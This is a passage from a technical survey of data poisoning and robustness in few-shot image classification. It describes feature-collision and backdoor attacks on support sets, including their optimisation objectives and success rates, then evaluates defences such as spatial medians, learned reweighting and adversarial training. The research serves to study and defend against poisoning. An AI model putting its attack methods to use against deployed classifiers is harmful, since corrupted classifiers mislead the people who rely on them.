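- **A different start.** They spent half the computation on an ordinary adversarial attack and began the joint attack from its result. On network B this was no better than the usual start, and on network A with rescaling it was worse.
- **Changing company.** They moved different clean images in and out of the support set during the optimisation, so that the poison could not depend on any one of them. With half the set poisoned, network B scored 30.0%, about the same as before. With a fifth poisoned, the attack lowered its accuracy only from 55.1% to 51.7%.
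- **Dropout.** They randomly switched off or disturbed some of the rescaling parameters in the attacker's model, a standard way to discourage reliance on details. In the best case network B fell to 26.5%, and the lead over the swap attack was again within the statistical error.

The failure of these remedies doesn't rule out overfitting, because each was tried on one small family of networks and with few settings. The experiments show only that an attacker who lacks the victim's model gains nothing from the computationally demanding joint optimisation, and that the joint attack usually does much less damage than in the white-box case.

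### Aiming at one chosen query

Some attackers need only one wrong answer. Feature collision, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2018, is the usual method for this. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label a particular photograph of a wolf, $x_t$, as a fox. The attacker takes a genuine photograph of a fox, $x_l$, and looks for a small change that gives it nearly the same embedding as the wolf. With $f$ for the encoder, the problem is

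$$\min_\delta\; \|f(x_l+\delta)-f(x_t)\| + \lambda\|\delta\|$$

The second term keeps the change small, so a person still sees a fox correctly labelled "fox", but the image's embedding now matches that of this one wolf. This is possible because an encoder compresses tens of thousands of pixel values into a much shorter vector, so very different images can share an embedding.

The outcome depends on the learning rule. A linear probe on a modern encoder has enough dimensions to fit all 25 support examples, whatever their labels. If it fits the poisoned example, it must give the wolf the same label, because the two embeddings coincide. A strong penalty on large weights can prevent the probe from fitting that example, so Wang and colleagues describe the attacker's label as very likely rather than certain.

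In a prototypical network the poisoned fox is only one vote in a mean. Let $D_F$ be the wolf query's distance from the fox prototype and $D_W$ its distance from the wolf prototype. If $T$ of the $K$ foxes collide with the query, and these foxes were originally close to their prototype, the distance $D_F$ shrinks by the factor $1-T/K$. The attack succeeds when

$$\left(1-\frac{T}{K}\right)D_F < D_W$$

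With five examples per class, one collision flips the query only if the query was already at least 80% as far from its own prototype as from the fox prototype. A typical wolf query, say 3 units from the wolf prototype and 10 from the fox prototype, takes four collisions to flip. In a one-shot task, a single collision always succeeds because the poisoned image alone determines the prototype.

Wang and colleagues extended feature collision to test classifiers built on CLIP and DINOv2, and found that both prototypical networks and linear probes withstand only a small number of poisoned examples. They made the attack stronger than the stealthy original by dropping the penalty on visible changes. When the attacker could alter examples in every class, they also corrupted the query's own class. For the linear probe, they did this by planting pictures of another class under the correct class's label,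 which an attentive person would notice. They tested each setting on only 20 tasks with one query per class, so each result rests on few predictions. The tests show that a better encoder doesn't make prototypical networks or linear probes safe against arbitrary replacement, but they give less evidence about how often an invisible collision works.

The attacker must know the query in advance. This is implausible when the query is a camera-trap picture that nobody has taken yet, but much more plausible when the attacker will supply the query, as in a face-recognition system that learns each person from a few photographs.

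### Planting a trigger

A backdoor avoids this requirement because its trigger works on any query the attacker can add it to. *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* first reports that attacks effective in ordinary training mostly fail in few-shot learning.

One study tested six attacks on 5-way 5-shot tasks. In the best-known attack, the attacker pastes a patch onto some images and relabels them as the target class. Against a pretrained network with a newly trained linear layer, its success rate was only 36.2%, compared with about 20% by chance. The patch barely changes an image's embedding, and with so few examples, the classifier can't learn to treat patched and clean images differently. It either ignores the patch or learns it at the expense of the real classes. A defender would also notice the attack at once, because one wrong label or odd pattern stands out among 25 images.

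One attack starts by optimising a trigger, a small patch covering under 4% of the image, so that adding it to any picture moves the embedding as far as possible from its original position. The attacker then makes faint changes to the support images, of at most 8 levels out of 255. These draw the embeddings of the target class towards those of pictures with the patch and push the other classes away from them. The patch itself never appears in the support set. A further term in the optimisation keeps every embedding fairly close to its original position, so that clean queries still work. When a query with the patch arrives, its embedding falls in a region that the classifier has learned to associate with the target class.

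| Classifier on miniImageNet | Clean accuracy without backdoor | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on a pretrained network | 71.4 | 65.5 | 89.1 |
| MAML | 65.2 | 63.6 | 81.2 |
| Prototypical networks | 69.9 | 61.6 | 60.1 |

Prototypical networks resist best, probably because they fit nothing to the support set. The new method also has its clearest lead against them, since no earlier attack got past about 21%. Its lead on the other two classifiers is smaller than it looks. An older attack that adds false reflections to images reached 69.8% against the linear layer at almost the same clean accuracy, and one with a visible pattern reached 77.1% against MAML. The new method's main advantage on these two classifiers is that it uses correct labels and an invisible pattern.

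With only one example per class, the backdoor still had a success rate of 77.1%. It was more effective with better encoders. On four versions of CLIP, its success rate was between 81.8% and 99.9%, with clean accuracy between 86.6% and 95.9%. The researchers suggest that CLIP places ordinary images in tight groups, leaving more empty space into which a trigger can move an embedding. They don't report CLIP's clean accuracy without the backdoor, so the backdoor's effect on clean accuracy is unknown for these models.

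The attack's success rate was still above 80% after ten more training passes over the original, clean support set. Changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue lowered the rate by at most about one percentage point. These changes leave fine detail largely intact, so compression or resizing would be a harder test.

The attack again transferred poorly between networks. Poison built on one of three small networks and used against another succeeded about 20% of the time on average, which is no better than chance. Building the poison on several networks at once raised the success rate to a little over 40%.

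### How realistic are the assumptions?

The attacks ask for quite different things from an attacker.

| Attack | Share of support set altered | Largest change per pixel | Knowledge needed besides the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaAttacker on miniImageNet | 4–40% | 3% | All the support images |
| Joint attack, white-box | 20% | 5% | All the support images and some seed queries |
| Joint attack, transfer on CIFAR-100 | 50–100% | 30–100% | The same, with a similar model in place of the victim's |
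| Feature collision | As little as one image | Small in the original, unlimited in Wang and colleagues' tests | The chosen query |
| Backdoor | 100% | 3% | None, but the attacker must add a patch to the queries |

The assumption about attackers' access to the model has changed most. The transfer results are reassuring for a laboratory that meta-trains its own small network and keeps it private, but they offer little reassurance to someone who freezes a public encoder. A prototypical classifier adds no parameters to that encoder, and a linear probe with a penalty on its weights has a single best solution, so an attacker with the encoder and the support set can rebuild the victim's classifier almost exactly. The very high backdoor rates on CLIP come from this setting.

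It is harder for an attacker to find out what the other support images are. One altered image out of 25 lowered MAML's accuracy by 9 to 15 points, but MetaAttacker had tailored it to the other 24. A stranger who uploads one picture of a jackal doesn't know which pictures the wildlife survey will use with it. Feature collision doesn't require this knowledge, because the attacker can make the poisoned fox image using only the encoder and the query.

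The size of the changes matters only if someone inspects the images. A change of 3% of the brightness range is hard to see. Oldewage and colleagues describe a 30% change as mostly imperceptible, but it would probably be visible. It is six times the limit in their own white-box test and nearly ten times the limit in the MetaAttacker and backdoor tests on miniImageNet. The modest transfer they found on CIFAR-100 therefore depended on probably visible changes to at least half the support set.

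The backdoor results assume an attacker who alters every support example. When the attacker altered only the five target-class images, the success rate fell from 89.1% to 54.0%. Full control is realistic if one dishonest supplier provides the whole set. The researchers also mention that the owner of a dataset could legitimately plant a backdoor in it to find out later whether someone has trained on it without permission.

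A supplier with that much control who only wants the classifier to fail may not need to alter any photographs. Given enough genuine ones, the supplier could search for a set that makes the classifier perform badly, as Agarwal and colleagues did. Faint perturbations are more useful to an attacker who controls only a few of the pictures, or who wants the classifier to make one particular mistake and otherwise behave normally.

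## Can bad support examples be outvoted or down-weighted?

When most of a class's examples are good, a classifier should be able to use them to outweigh the bad ones. A mean does not do this, because a single example can shift it any distance. The simplest remedies keep the encoder and the nearest-prototype rule and replace only the averaging step. More complex ones train a network to find the examples that don't belong.

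### The spatial median

On a line, the median of five numbers is the middle one. Four embeddings at 0 and one at −50 have a mean of −10 but a median of 0. Vectors have no such order, so there is no middle one to pick. But the median of a set of numbers is also the point with the smallest total distance to them, and this definition works in any number of dimensions:

$$p_{\text{med}} = \arg\min_p \sum_{i=1}^{K} \|p-h_i\|$$

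The spatial median of the embeddings $h_1,\dots,h_K$ is the point that minimises the total distance to them. Every example pulls on it with the same strength, however far away it is. The mean minimises the total squared distance, which gives a remote example a large influence.

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of examples that somebody must replace to move an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean, one example is enough. For the spatial median, it takes half. Suppose that $m$ of the $K$ examples are bad and that all the good embeddings lie within a distance $r$ of some centre. Far from that centre, the good examples all pull back in nearly the same direction, and the bad ones cannot balance them while they are in the minority. Working out the balance of forces shows that the median is never further from the centre than

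$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{m}{K-m}\right)^2}}$$

With five examples, this is $1.03r$ for one bad example and $1.34r$ for two. For three there is no limit.

No formula gives the spatial median directly. Liang and colleagues, who proposed it as a replacement for the mean in prototypical networks, compute it by repeated averaging. Starting from a guess $p$, they replace it with a weighted mean of the embeddings in which example $i$ has a weight proportional to

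$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\|p-h_i\|^2+\epsilon^2}}$$

and then repeat with the new $p$. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when $p$ lands exactly on an example. Remote examples therefore get small weights, so the median is itself a way of down-weighting. It takes very little computation, and only once per class.

### Weighting by similarity

A more direct approach is to score each example by how well it agrees with the others in its class. Liang and colleagues use the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles:

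$$a_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(h_i,h_j)$$

A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the prototype is the weighted mean:

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(a_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j/T)}, \qquad p=\sum_i w_i h_i$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the weighting favours typical examples. At a very high temperature, the weights are nearly equal and the prototype is close to the ordinary mean. When $T$ is near zero, almost all the weight goes to the most typical example.

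Suppose the support set for "jackal" contains three jackals, an otter and a wolf. Any two jackals have a similarity of 0.6, and every other pair has 0.3. Each image's score is its average similarity to the other four, so the jackals score 0.45 and the mislabelled images score 0.30. At the temperature of 0.2 that Liang and colleagues chose, weighting the images by these scores reduces the mislabelled images' share of the prototype from 40% to 24%. If both mislabelled images are instead foxes, with a similarity of 0.6 to each other, their scores rise to 0.375 and their share falls only to 31%.

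Liang and colleagues also tried scores based on distance instead of cosine similarity. They preferred soft weights to discarding examples, because discarding requires either knowing how many examples are bad or setting a threshold, and a suitable threshold may differ from class to class.

### Why these rules gain so little

On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet with two random swaps per class, the mean reaches 51.4% accuracy, the spatial median 51.9% and cosine weighting 52.4%. The oracle, which leaves out the wrong images, reaches 62.6%. The median therefore closes about 4% of the gap between the mean and the oracle, and cosine weighting closes about 9%. With one wrong image out of five, the median closes about a fifth of the gap (63.2%, against 62.4% for the mean and 66.1% for the oracle). Neither the median nor cosine weighting measurably reduces accuracy on clean support sets.

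These gains are small for an estimator with the best possible breakdown point. The breakdown point only determines whether bad examples can move an estimate without limit, but a prototype is already useless for nearest-prototype classification once it has moved halfway to the next class. The limit of $1.34r$ therefore helps only if $r$, the spread of the good embeddings, is small compared with the distance between classes.

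Bad examples move the median much less when each class is tightly clustered. Suppose the jackal folder contains three jackals and two foxes, and the centres of the two classes are 10 units apart. Every embedding lies at a distance $r$ from the centre of its true class, in a direction at right angles to all the others, which is roughly how random variation behaves in many dimensions. The mean moves 4 units towards the foxes for any $r$. The median moves only 0.7 units if $r$ is 1, but 3.6 units if $r$ is 10. At $r = 10$, two jackals are 14.1 units apart and a jackal and a fox are 17.3 units apart, so the five points are almost equally far from one another and the jackals do not form a compact majority that would keep the median near their centre. The guarantee still holds, but it allows the prototype to lie 13.4 units from the jackal centre, which is further than the fox centre.

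This fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that the classes in such networks are wide relative to the gaps between them. It also explains why the median barely beats the mean even with more examples. With four wrong images out of ten, the median scores 59.9%, the mean 59.5% and the oracle 69.3%.

Stricter weighting helps only up to a point. Of the fixed rules Liang and colleagues tried, distance-based weighting with a low temperature worked best against two random swaps. It scored 53.8% with the swaps and lost 0.7 points on clean support sets. Lowering the temperature further cut accuracy to 44.1% with the swaps and 56.8% without them, because the prototype then depended on one or two images. A user also has to choose the temperature without knowing how many examples are wrong.

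### Relabelling by clustering

The rules above treat each class separately. But a fox mislabelled as a jackal should also resemble the pictures labelled as foxes, and *RNNP* (Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri, 2020) uses this resemblance to move mislabelled examples back to their correct classes. The method needs no training and can replace the last step of any prototype-based classifier.

For every support embedding $h_i$ and every other embedding $h_j$ with the same label, the method first adds the mixture $0.8h_i+0.2h_j$ as an unlabelled point, which gives 100 extra points in a 5-way 5-shot task. It then pools these points with the 25 support embeddings and one query, and runs soft k-means, a clustering procedure, starting from the ordinary class means. In each round, every point receives a degree of membership in each cluster according to its distance from the cluster's centre, and each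 centre then moves to the mean of all the points, weighted by their membership in that cluster. After three rounds, the centres become the new prototypes. The labels affect only the starting centres and the choice of which embeddings to mix, so a mislabelled fox can still end up in the fox cluster.

The mixtures need to be unlabelled because, if each kept its parents' label, their average would be exactly the old class mean and nothing would change. Mazumder and colleagues tried keeping the labels and found no change.

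With Mazumder and colleagues' 12-layer encoder, the method raised the accuracy of prototypical networks from 64.6% to 69.0% with two random swaps per class, and from 73.3% to 77.5% with ten examples per class and four swaps. These are the best of five runs, but picking the best run can't account for gains of more than four points. When Liang and colleagues repeated the test with their four-layer encoder, accuracy rose only from 51.4% to 51.6%. The difference in encoders is the most likely reason. Clustering can only correct labels if the classes form separate clusters, and on clean tasks the 12-layer encoder reached 80.5% accuracy and the four-layer one 68.3%. Images from outside the task also have no correct cluster, and Liang and colleagues point out that clustering implicitly assumes every wrong image belongs to another class in the task.

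Mazumder and colleagues also tried Co-teaching+ and JoCoR, two established methods for large datasets with wrong labels. Both train a pair of networks and use them to select or check the examples that are probably correct. They lowered accuracy from 65.1% to just under 60% when applied to a support set. Such methods generally rely on networks learning correct examples before wrong ones, but with 25 images a network fits everything almost at once.

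### Learning which examples to ignore

Fixed rules cannot adapt to how a particular encoder arranges its embeddings, so the next step is to learn the rule. *Robust Few-Shot Learning for User-Provided Data* (2020) made an early attempt with RapNets, a method for support sets supplied by ordinary users. RapNets uses learned attention weights to suppress both mislabelled examples and images that represent their class poorly. The network that computes these weights reads the examples as a sequence, although their order has no meaning.

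TraNFS, Liang and colleagues' main proposal, avoids this with a transformer, a network that can process a set of vectors without regard to their order. TraNFS turns a support set into prototypes as follows.

1. The frozen encoder computes an embedding for each of the 25 images, and a linear map reduces it to 128 numbers.
2. Five further vectors, the class tokens, join the set, one for each class. They begin as fixed random vectors. After the last layer, the vector at a class token's position is the prototype of that class.
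3. Each class has a learned class encoding, a vector that TraNFS adds to the class's token and to all its examples. Without it, the transformer could not tell which images share a label.
4. Two or three layers of self-attention process the 30 vectors together.

In self-attention, every vector $z_i$ becomes a weighted combination of all the vectors in the set:

$$z_i'=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,C z_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\big((Az_i)\cdot(Bz_j)/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_k \exp\!\big((Az_i)\cdot(Bz_k)/\sqrt{d}\big)}$$

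The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ are learned, and $d$ is the length of the vectors they produce. This resembles similarity weighting with a softmax, except that training determines what counts as similar and the comparison covers all five classes. Each layer does this eight times in parallel with different matrices.

Liang and colleagues inspected the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ in a task with two mislabelled images per class. In the first layer, each class token mostly combined the examples of its own class, much as a mean would. In later layers, the tokens gave less weight to the mislabelled images, though not to all of them. A single layer did not beat the plain mean because a token must hold some summary of the class before examples can be compared with it.

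The wrong labels in meta-training are deliberate, so the program knows which examples are bad. It minimises a sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{query}} + 5\,L_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{flag}}$$

$L_{\text{query}}$ is the usual error on the queries. $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the squared distance between each prototype and the mean of that class's correctly labelled examples, which is the prototype the oracle would use. $L_{\text{flag}}$ is the error of a small classifier that predicts from the transformer's output for each support image whether its label is wrong. Once the prototypes are computed, TraNFS classifies queries exactly as a prototypical network does, so it adds no computation per query.

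The table gives accuracies on 5-way tasks from miniImageNet in per cent.

| Wrong images per class | Mean | Cosine weighting | TraNFS | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None out of 5 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 68.2 |
| 1 of 5, random swap | 62.4 | 63.5 | 65.1 | 66.1 |
| 2 of 5, random swaps | 51.4 | 52.4 | 56.7 | 62.6 |
| 2 of 5, paired swaps | 47.8 | 49.4 | 54.0 | 62.6 |
| 2 of 5, outliers | 57.1 | 58.4 | 59.0 | 62.6 |
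| 3 of 5, random swaps | 38.3 | 39.9 | 42.6 | 56.9 |
| 1 of 3, random swap | 48.8 | 49.6 | 53.8 | 56.9 |
| 4 of 10, random swaps | 59.5 | 59.9 | 64.6 | 69.3 |

With one random swap in five images, TraNFS closes almost three quarters of the gap between the mean and the oracle. With two random swaps it closes 47%, and with two paired swaps 41.7%. Its advantage is smallest on outliers, where cosine weighting does nearly as well without any training, possibly because TraNFS can compare a swapped image with the support images of its true class, while an outlier's true class has no support images.

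Liang and colleagues varied the losses to see which matter. Without $L_{\text{clean}}$, accuracy with two random swaps fell to 53.1%, and accuracy on clean support sets fell from 68.5% to 63.8%. Training towards a clean prototype is therefore important even for learning to average good examples. Leaving out $L_{\text{flag}}$ lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, which suggests that the network learns most of what it needs to recognise wrong labels from the other two losses.

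### Rejection in general, or of familiar noise?

Most of TraNFS's advantage comes from meta-training on tasks with wrong labels. When meta-trained only on clean tasks, the same transformer scored 52.9% with two random swaps per class, 1.4 points higher than averaging the support examples. Meta-training on a mixture of clean and contaminated tasks raised its score to 56.7%.

Similar training did not help simpler methods. When Liang and colleagues added wrong labels to the meta-training of an ordinary prototypical network, it scored 51.7% instead of 51.4%, and the spatial median did not improve either. A mean has no adjustable part that could learn to ignore an example, so training can change only the encoder, which learns best from correct labels.

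Since the advantage depends on practice, it could be limited to the kind of noise in the practice tasks. TraNFS cannot have relied on memorised classes, because its practice tasks included neither the test classes nor, in the outlier tests, the classes from which the outliers came. It also works with unfamiliar amounts of noise. A version trained with only one wrong image per class scored 55.8% with two and 41.7% with three, within about a point of the version trained on the best mixture of noise levels. These figures hardly support Liang and colleagues' conclusion that practice at a single level does not carry over well to others. However, practice with three wrong images in every class did fail, leaving the network at 50.4% even on clean support sets.

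It is much less clear whether the skill carries over from one kind of error to another. The outlier tests used different outlier classes for meta-training and the final test, and the paired-swap tests used new pairs in every task. These precautions make sense only if the network was meta-trained on the same kind of error it was tested on. Liang and colleagues do not report how a network meta-trained on random swaps handles paired swaps or outliers. This matters because users rarely know in advance which kind of error a support set contains.

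TraNFS also has to be retrained for each new encoder. It was trained on 200,000 practice tasks to compare the embeddings of one four-layer network, whereas the spatial median works with any encoder without training. A better encoder also makes the classes more compact, which should help fixed rules such as the spatial median most, so TraNFS's lead over them may be smaller with the encoders people use now than with the four-layer network.

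### Cluttered backgrounds and foreign images

A correctly labelled photograph can mislead too. If a jackal fills a tenth of the frame and grass fills the rest, the embedding mostly represents grass. *Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises* therefore treats cluttered images and foreign images (outliers) as one problem. Its method, DETA++, evaluates parts of images instead of whole images while fine-tuning a pretrained encoder on the support set. It can adjust either the whole encoder or a small add-on module, and it needs no meta-training of its own.

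At each of 40 fine-tuning steps, DETA++ cuts a few random regions out of every support image, each typically half as wide and half as high as the image. It computes two scores for every region. The first, $\phi$, is the region's average cosine similarity to regions of other images with the same label. Regions of the same image don't count, since an image would otherwise vouch for itself. The second, $\psi$, is the average similarity to regions with other labels. Within each class, a region's weight is then proportional to

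$$\exp(\phi-\psi)$$

A patch of jackal fur resembles patches in the other jackal photographs and little else, so it gets a high weight. A patch of grass resembles patches in every folder, and a patch of deer resembles few patches anywhere, so both get lower weights. An image's weight is the average of its regions' weights. Because random regions vary a lot, DETA++ smooths this average by adding 70% of the old value to 30% of the new one at each step.

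Regions and images whose weight falls below a threshold count as noise. The remaining images form a weighted prototype for each class, and two losses then adjust the encoder. The first loss pulls the good regions towards the prototype of their class, in proportion to their weights. The second pushes the classifier towards giving every class equal probability on the noisy regions, so that grass ends up equally close to all the prototypes.

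DETA++ also stores the highest-weighted regions of each class, keeping twice as many regions as there are images in the class. During fine-tuning, it pastes them onto other images of the same class to create more examples. After fine-tuning, it averages the embeddings of each class's stored regions to get the final prototype, and assigns each query to the class with the nearest prototype.

The tests followed DETA's set-up, with the same six encoders and ten image collections. The table shows mean accuracy (%) across the collections and encoders.

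| Share of foreign images in the support set | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without a defence | 78.1 | 73.1 | 67.6 | 56.1 | 38.3 |
| Fine-tuning with DETA++ | 81.7 | 77.2 | 72.1 | 60.6 | 43.1 |

DETA++ improved accuracy for every encoder at every contamination level. When 30% of the images were foreign, it gained 4.5 points on average, compared with about 3.3 for the older version, DETA. But DETA++ also gained 3.7 points with no foreign images, so most of its benefit comes from a generally better classifier. As the share of foreign images rose from 0% to 30%, accuracy fell by 10.5 points without DETA++ and by 9.6 points with it, which means the defence prevented less than a tenth of the damage.

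*Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises* attributes the gain on uncontaminated sets to the removal of background clutter. This has some support, since accuracy with MoCo, an encoder trained on unlabelled images, fell from 77.8% to 74.5% when the threshold was so low that hardly anything counted as noise. But the extra regions and pasted images also give the encoder more varied training material, which could help even if every background were plain. The experiments introduce the region weights and the first loss at the same time, so they don't isolate the effect of the weights.

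DETA++ adds a modest amount of computation. For MoCo, a fine-tuning step took 0.28 seconds instead of 0.17, or about 11 seconds instead of 7 for a whole task, and the time to classify a query barely changed. DETA++ also has more settings to tune than ordinary fine-tuning, including the threshold, the size of the regions and the strength of the second loss.

Queries can also be foreign or cluttered. A camera trap set up for five animals will also photograph deer, and a classifier that must choose among the five will label each deer as one of them. To test how well DETA++ handles foreign queries, the researchers adapted CLIP to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet with 16 images per class and showed it images from five other collections. They set the cut-off so that the classifier accepted 95% of the genuine queries. At that setting, it also accepted 39.5% of the foreign queries without DETA++, 33.5%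 with the best competing method and 30.9% with DETA++.

This experiment covers only part of the problem, because its support set had no foreign images and it measured how well the system rejects foreign queries, not how accurately it labels cluttered ones. It also used a different final classifier from the earlier tests. On a collection of textures, the system did slightly worse with DETA++ than without it, accepting 41.6% of the foreign images instead of 39.3%. The proposed explanation is that a texture has no background to remove.

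### Repair instead of removal

All these methods reduce the influence of a suspect example, which in a small class means losing part of the evidence. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-guided Diffusion for Noise Few-Shot Learning*, try to repair the example instead. In encoders such as CLIP, the embeddings of a class vary mainly along a few directions. If $U$ is a matrix whose columns are these directions, the part of an embedding $h_i$ that they cannot explain is

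$$e_i=\|h_i-UU^\top h_i\|^2$$

An example is suspect if $e_i$ is large and its embedding does not match the meaning of the class name. A diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, then produces a substitute embedding. A penalty steers the substitute towards the main directions of the class.

With CLIP as the encoder, the method scored 90.6% on clean 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet, 80.0% with two swapped labels per class and 63.8% with three. These scores are much higher than those of TraNFS, but they are weak evidence of the repair's value, because the encoder is much stronger and the class name supplies evidence from outside the support set. The scores are also less exact than they look, since the same system reached 87.9% at zero contamination in the tests with outliers, where the two kinds of test should be identical. The method also has to estimate the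 main directions of a class from the same five images. If three of them show jackals and two show foxes, the foxes can contribute a main direction of their own, and their embeddings would then pass the geometric check.

Researchers have also continued to develop learned weighting. In *Graph Attention Prototype Network for Robust Few-Shot Classification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) connect the support and query images in a graph, pass information along its links, and give each example a weight that falls exponentially with its distance from the class centre. A steep fall suppresses bad examples but also unusual good ones, the same compromise as with the temperature in similarity weighting. Liu and colleagues report gains of 3% to 8% over earlier methods in 5-way 5-shot tasks on four image collections. Their network took 35 seconds to process 200 tasks, compared with 17 seconds for a prototypical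 network.

### What an attacker could do

The accuracies above are not evidence of security against poisoning, because none of the experiments included an attacker who optimises the bad examples. Unlike random mistakes, an attacker can respond to a defence. Liang and colleagues tested their methods on mislabelled images and outliers, Mazumder and colleagues tested theirs on mislabelled images, and the tests of DETA++ used foreign images and cluttered ones.

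An attacker can exploit cosine weighting without any optimisation. In the example with three jackals and two foxes, if the attacker supplies the same fox photograph twice, the copies have a similarity of 1. This raises their scores to 0.475, above the jackals' 0.45, and gives them a combined 43% of the prototype, slightly more than in a plain mean. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of an embedding, but length still counts in the weighted sum. An embedding that points the same way as the others but is a thousand times longer would receive a normal weight and move the prototype far away. In principle, the rule has no better breakdown point than the mean, although real encoders limit how long an embedding can become.

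The spatial median has a worst-case guarantee as long as fewer than half of a class's examples are bad, but the guarantee loosens as the class becomes more spread out. Trimming the most extreme distances from a query to a class's examples makes it possible to prove that a particular prediction cannot change, which is a more useful guarantee.

Learned weighting may be easier to attack than its accuracy suggests. A white-box attacker can differentiate through a transformer like the one in TraNFS, as MetaAttacker does through MAML, and search for an image that harms classification while still appearing to belong to its labelled class. Training on swapped labels does not prepare the network for such an image.

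None of these methods has a clean majority to rely on if the attacker faintly alters every image in a class, as in the backdoor attack on whole support sets. When five jackal embeddings all shift by the same amount in the same direction, the median shifts with them. The distances between them stay the same, so distance-based weights do not change.

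## Does adversarial training protect against a poisoned support set?

Adversarial training is the standard defence against faint alterations, including those that affect every image in a class. For each training image, the program looks for the small change that most raises the network's error, then adjusts the network to lower the error on the altered image. Several groups have adapted this to few-shot learning and report large gains. But nearly all of them protect the query, and there is very little evidence on whether the same training helps against a poisoned support set.

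### Two problems under one name

Let $g_\theta(S)$ be the classifier that a method with weights $\theta$ builds from the support set $S$, and let $L$ be its error on a query $x$ with label $y$. If the attacker alters queries, training has to solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{S}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(S),\,x+\delta,\,y\big)\Big]$$

If the attacker alters the support set, it has to solve

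$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, L\big(g_\theta(S+\delta),\,x,\,y\big)\Big]$$

An attacker who perturbs queries can choose a new $\delta$ for each one, but an attacker who perturbs the support set has to find one set of changes that causes errors on all the queries. Adversarial training against support-set attacks also takes more computation, because the classifier has to be rebuilt at every step of the attack.

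Most work on "adversarially robust few-shot learning" addresses attacks on the query (test) images rather than the support set. Xu and colleagues drew this distinction in 2020, noting that MetaAttacker leaves the test images untouched, unlike the attacks in earlier robustness studies.

### Adversarial querying

Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, introduced the best-known method, adversarial querying. Each round of meta-training has four steps:

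1. Draw a support set and some queries.
2. Build a classifier from the unaltered support set.
3. Alter each query, within the limit $\epsilon$, to raise this classifier's error as far as possible.
4. Adjust the initial network to lower the error on the altered queries, passing the gradient back through step 2.

If the attack in step 3 takes $n$ steps, meta-training needs $n+1$ times as many gradient steps as usual. The table shows accuracies in per cent on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet. Robust accuracy is the share of queries that the classifier still gets right after a 20-step attack that changes pixels by at most 8 levels out of 255. R2-D2 and MetaOptNet freeze the encoder at test time and fit only a linear classifier. R2-D2 uses ridge regression, and MetaOptNet uses a support vector machine.

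| Classifier | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, robust | Adversarial querying, clean | Adversarial querying, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 70.2 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 28.0 |
| R2-D2 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 57.9 | 31.5 |
| MetaOptNet | 78.1 | 0.0 | 60.7 | 28.1 |

The attack succeeds on every query when the model has no defence. Adversarial querying makes the attack less effective, but it also lowers clean accuracy by 15 to 18 points, and the attack still flips about half of the answers that would have been correct.

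Goldblum and colleagues also tried adding robustness only at test time, by adversarially fine-tuning an ordinary MAML network on the support set. Robust accuracy on miniImageNet rose from 0.03% to just 1.55%, while clean accuracy fell from 60.3% to 32.5%. The 25 support images were evidently too few for the network to learn robustness.

### Perturbing the support images as well

In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues altered both the support and query images during meta-training. The table shows MAML's robust accuracy on 5-way 5-shot tasks after either ordinary or adversarial fine-tuning at test time.

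| Images altered in meta-training | miniImageNet, ordinary | miniImageNet, adversarial | Omniglot, ordinary | Omniglot, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.6 | 82.3 | 87.9 |
| Queries | 23.1 | 23.3 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| Queries and support | 22.6 | 23.0 | 77.7 | 95.7 |

Altering the support images did not improve results. On Omniglot, it also made the network depend on adversarial fine-tuning. Without that fine-tuning, the network was less robust than one with no adversarial training. Goldblum and colleagues describe this dependence as general, but on miniImageNet the effect is half a point.

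The extra attacks also double the attack computation. Timings in *Long-term Cross Adversarial Training* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) fit this estimate. Prototypical networks took 17.7 hours to train with a baseline that applies adversarial training throughout each task, and 8.4 hours with adversarial querying. The two methods had nearly the same robust accuracy on 5-shot tasks, at 25.9% and 26.0%.

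These results are a good reason not to use adversarial fine-tuning on the support set if the attacker can alter only the queries. They don't show whether it helps against poisoning, because every test used a clean support set and altered queries. The attack simulated in training also differs from poisoning. Adversarial fine-tuning alters a support image to raise the error on that image, whereas a poisoner alters it to make the finished classifier fail on other images.

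Goldblum and colleagues considered altering only the support images but rejected the idea as unsuited to their goal. They describe this approach as maximising accuracy on clean test images after robust fine-tuning, which is close to the right goal for someone worried about a poisoned support set.

### Where the robustness comes from

MAML has an inner loop, which adapts the network to a task's support set, and an outer loop, which improves the initial weights. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, investigated which of them needs adversarial training. They gave each loop its own weight for robustness:

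$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{tasks}}\big[L_Q(\theta')+\gamma_{\text{out}}R_Q(\theta')\big],\qquad \theta'=\arg\min_{\theta'}\big[L_S(\theta')+\gamma_{\text{in}}R_S(\theta')\big]$$

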